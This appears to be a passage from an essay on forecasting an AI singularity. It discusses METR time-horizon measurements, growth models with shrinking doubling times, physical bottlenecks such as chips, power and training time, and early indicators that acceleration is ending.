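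In March 2026, METR corrected a modeling assumption, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that limit. The measurements therefore become unreliable just when they would begin to show clearly whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking.

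Unlike a population, a time horizon could also become infinite in principle, so its curve need not break before t₀. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs between failures. A model that stopped making mistakes on the kind of tasks METR uses would have an infinite horizon. Yet reaching t₀ might not matter much, because the model would be perfectly reliable only at a fairly narrow range of work and could still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas.

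A singularity would be hard to date even for someone who knew every constant in the growth model exactly. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, took a model by Chan and colleagues in which the quality of AI software first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 0.76 times as long, so that all the doublings take 19 months in total. When Li and colleagues let the improvements arrive at random times instead, the 90 percent range for the singularity was about 10 to 32 months. When the expected doubling time has fallen to one month, the range is still about 2 to 7 months, which is narrower in calendar time but not relative to the time left.

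They also asked how soon such an observer could tell shrinking doubling times from steady ones. For a 5 percent chance of error, their approximate formula gives about eight doublings, by which point only about a tenth of the expected time remains. Real observers know less, because they have to estimate the shrinkage and decide what counts as an improvement.

### No twenty-year childhood

The best reason to think AI could follow an accelerating curve for longer than population did is that AI doesn't need twenty years to produce a new generation. Engineers can copy a model as soon as they finish training it, and every copy starts with everything the original learned. They can also give every copy a better way of running the software within hours. Some feedback loops are even faster. In Ord's example, an AI system improves its scaffold, the instructions and tools that direct its model, which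 can take seconds.

A limit like the 4 percent one can also be applied to an AI curve. Suppose a doubling can never take less than one month. The curve that starts with a 4-month doubling and shortens each one by 10 percent must then fail after 30 months, but by that time the horizon has grown about 9,100-fold. The doomsday curve allowed less than a threefold increase between 1958 and the 4 percent limit. An AI curve could therefore fail well before its singularity and still correctly forecast an enormous increase.

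With a minimum of three months, though, the same curve fails after 10 months and a sevenfold increase. Past doublings don't show which minimum is right. The right minimum depends on the slowest step that AI progress requires.

### Chips, power and experiments

Many of those steps are slow. Training a large model takes weeks or months. Chip factories, and many power stations and grid connections, take several years to build, and Ord expects a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology to take decades. Large experiments also need scarce computing power, so a million extra AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting for the same machines. Ord thinks the fastest loops would run out of improvements if everything else stayed the same, because they change only a small part of the system. An AI that keeps rewriting its own scaffold without changing the model inside it would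 probably soon stop getting better.

Defenders of a software-only explosion reply that better algorithms can get more out of existing chips. This is enough only if, as in Alexander's argument, the returns to research outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Li and colleagues call the ratio of the two r, so r must be above 1. One estimate they cite has a 90 percent range from 0.727 to 2.094. They turned that range into an illustrative distribution, which gave a 74 percent chance that r is above 1. In those cases the median wait was about 17 months, but 7 percent of the waits were longer than ten years and the average was infinite. They stress that these are not forecasts. With a range this wide, the present evidence does little to constrain a date, and the date for population was similarly sensitive to small changes in the exponent.

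Slow steps undermine a predicted singularity date more than they undermine the prospect of rapid change. Li and colleagues show that any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it removes the singularity from their model. But with a three-month delay, software quality still eventually grows faster than any exponential, with its logarithm doubling about every six months. Ord similarly points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would take a year. He considers this dangerous enough even without a singularity.

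He expects growth to accelerate while automation shortens the loop, continue at a fast but constant rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally flatten near some limit. The limit on how short the loop can get seems to me the hardest part of the software case to answer, because it applies however clever the researchers are. It also doesn't determine how large the change will be.

### What would show first

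Falling births were an early sign that population growth would slow, and some limits on AI should also be visible in advance. Factories, power stations and grid connections take years to plan, so a shortage would show up in orders and construction before it affected the models. Ord proposes requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and for the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practices on tasks with answers a computer can check. If those times stopped getting shorter while the models kept improving, that would be a sign that acceleration was ending, like the 1963 peak in the population growth rate.

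The trend could also end without warning. AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answers, and progress could stall in fields where it can't. Governments or companies could also decide to slow down. Ord lists speed limits and enforced pauses among the possible responses to the risks of rapid progress. Like the 1960 peoplo-stat, these would end the trend through a decision that can't be predicted from a growth curve.

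Forecasters who can't predict a date may still be able to name a condition to watch. Zaccone and colleagues modeled a population of humanoid robots, using scenarios in which it rises from about 10,000 in 2025 to a billion in 2050. The year in which robots would outnumber people varied widely with the assumptions. The condition for self-sustaining growth, that robots build new robots faster than the old ones wear out, depended less on them. Factory records could show whether robots were meeting this condition well before there were enough of them to affect any curve of the total.
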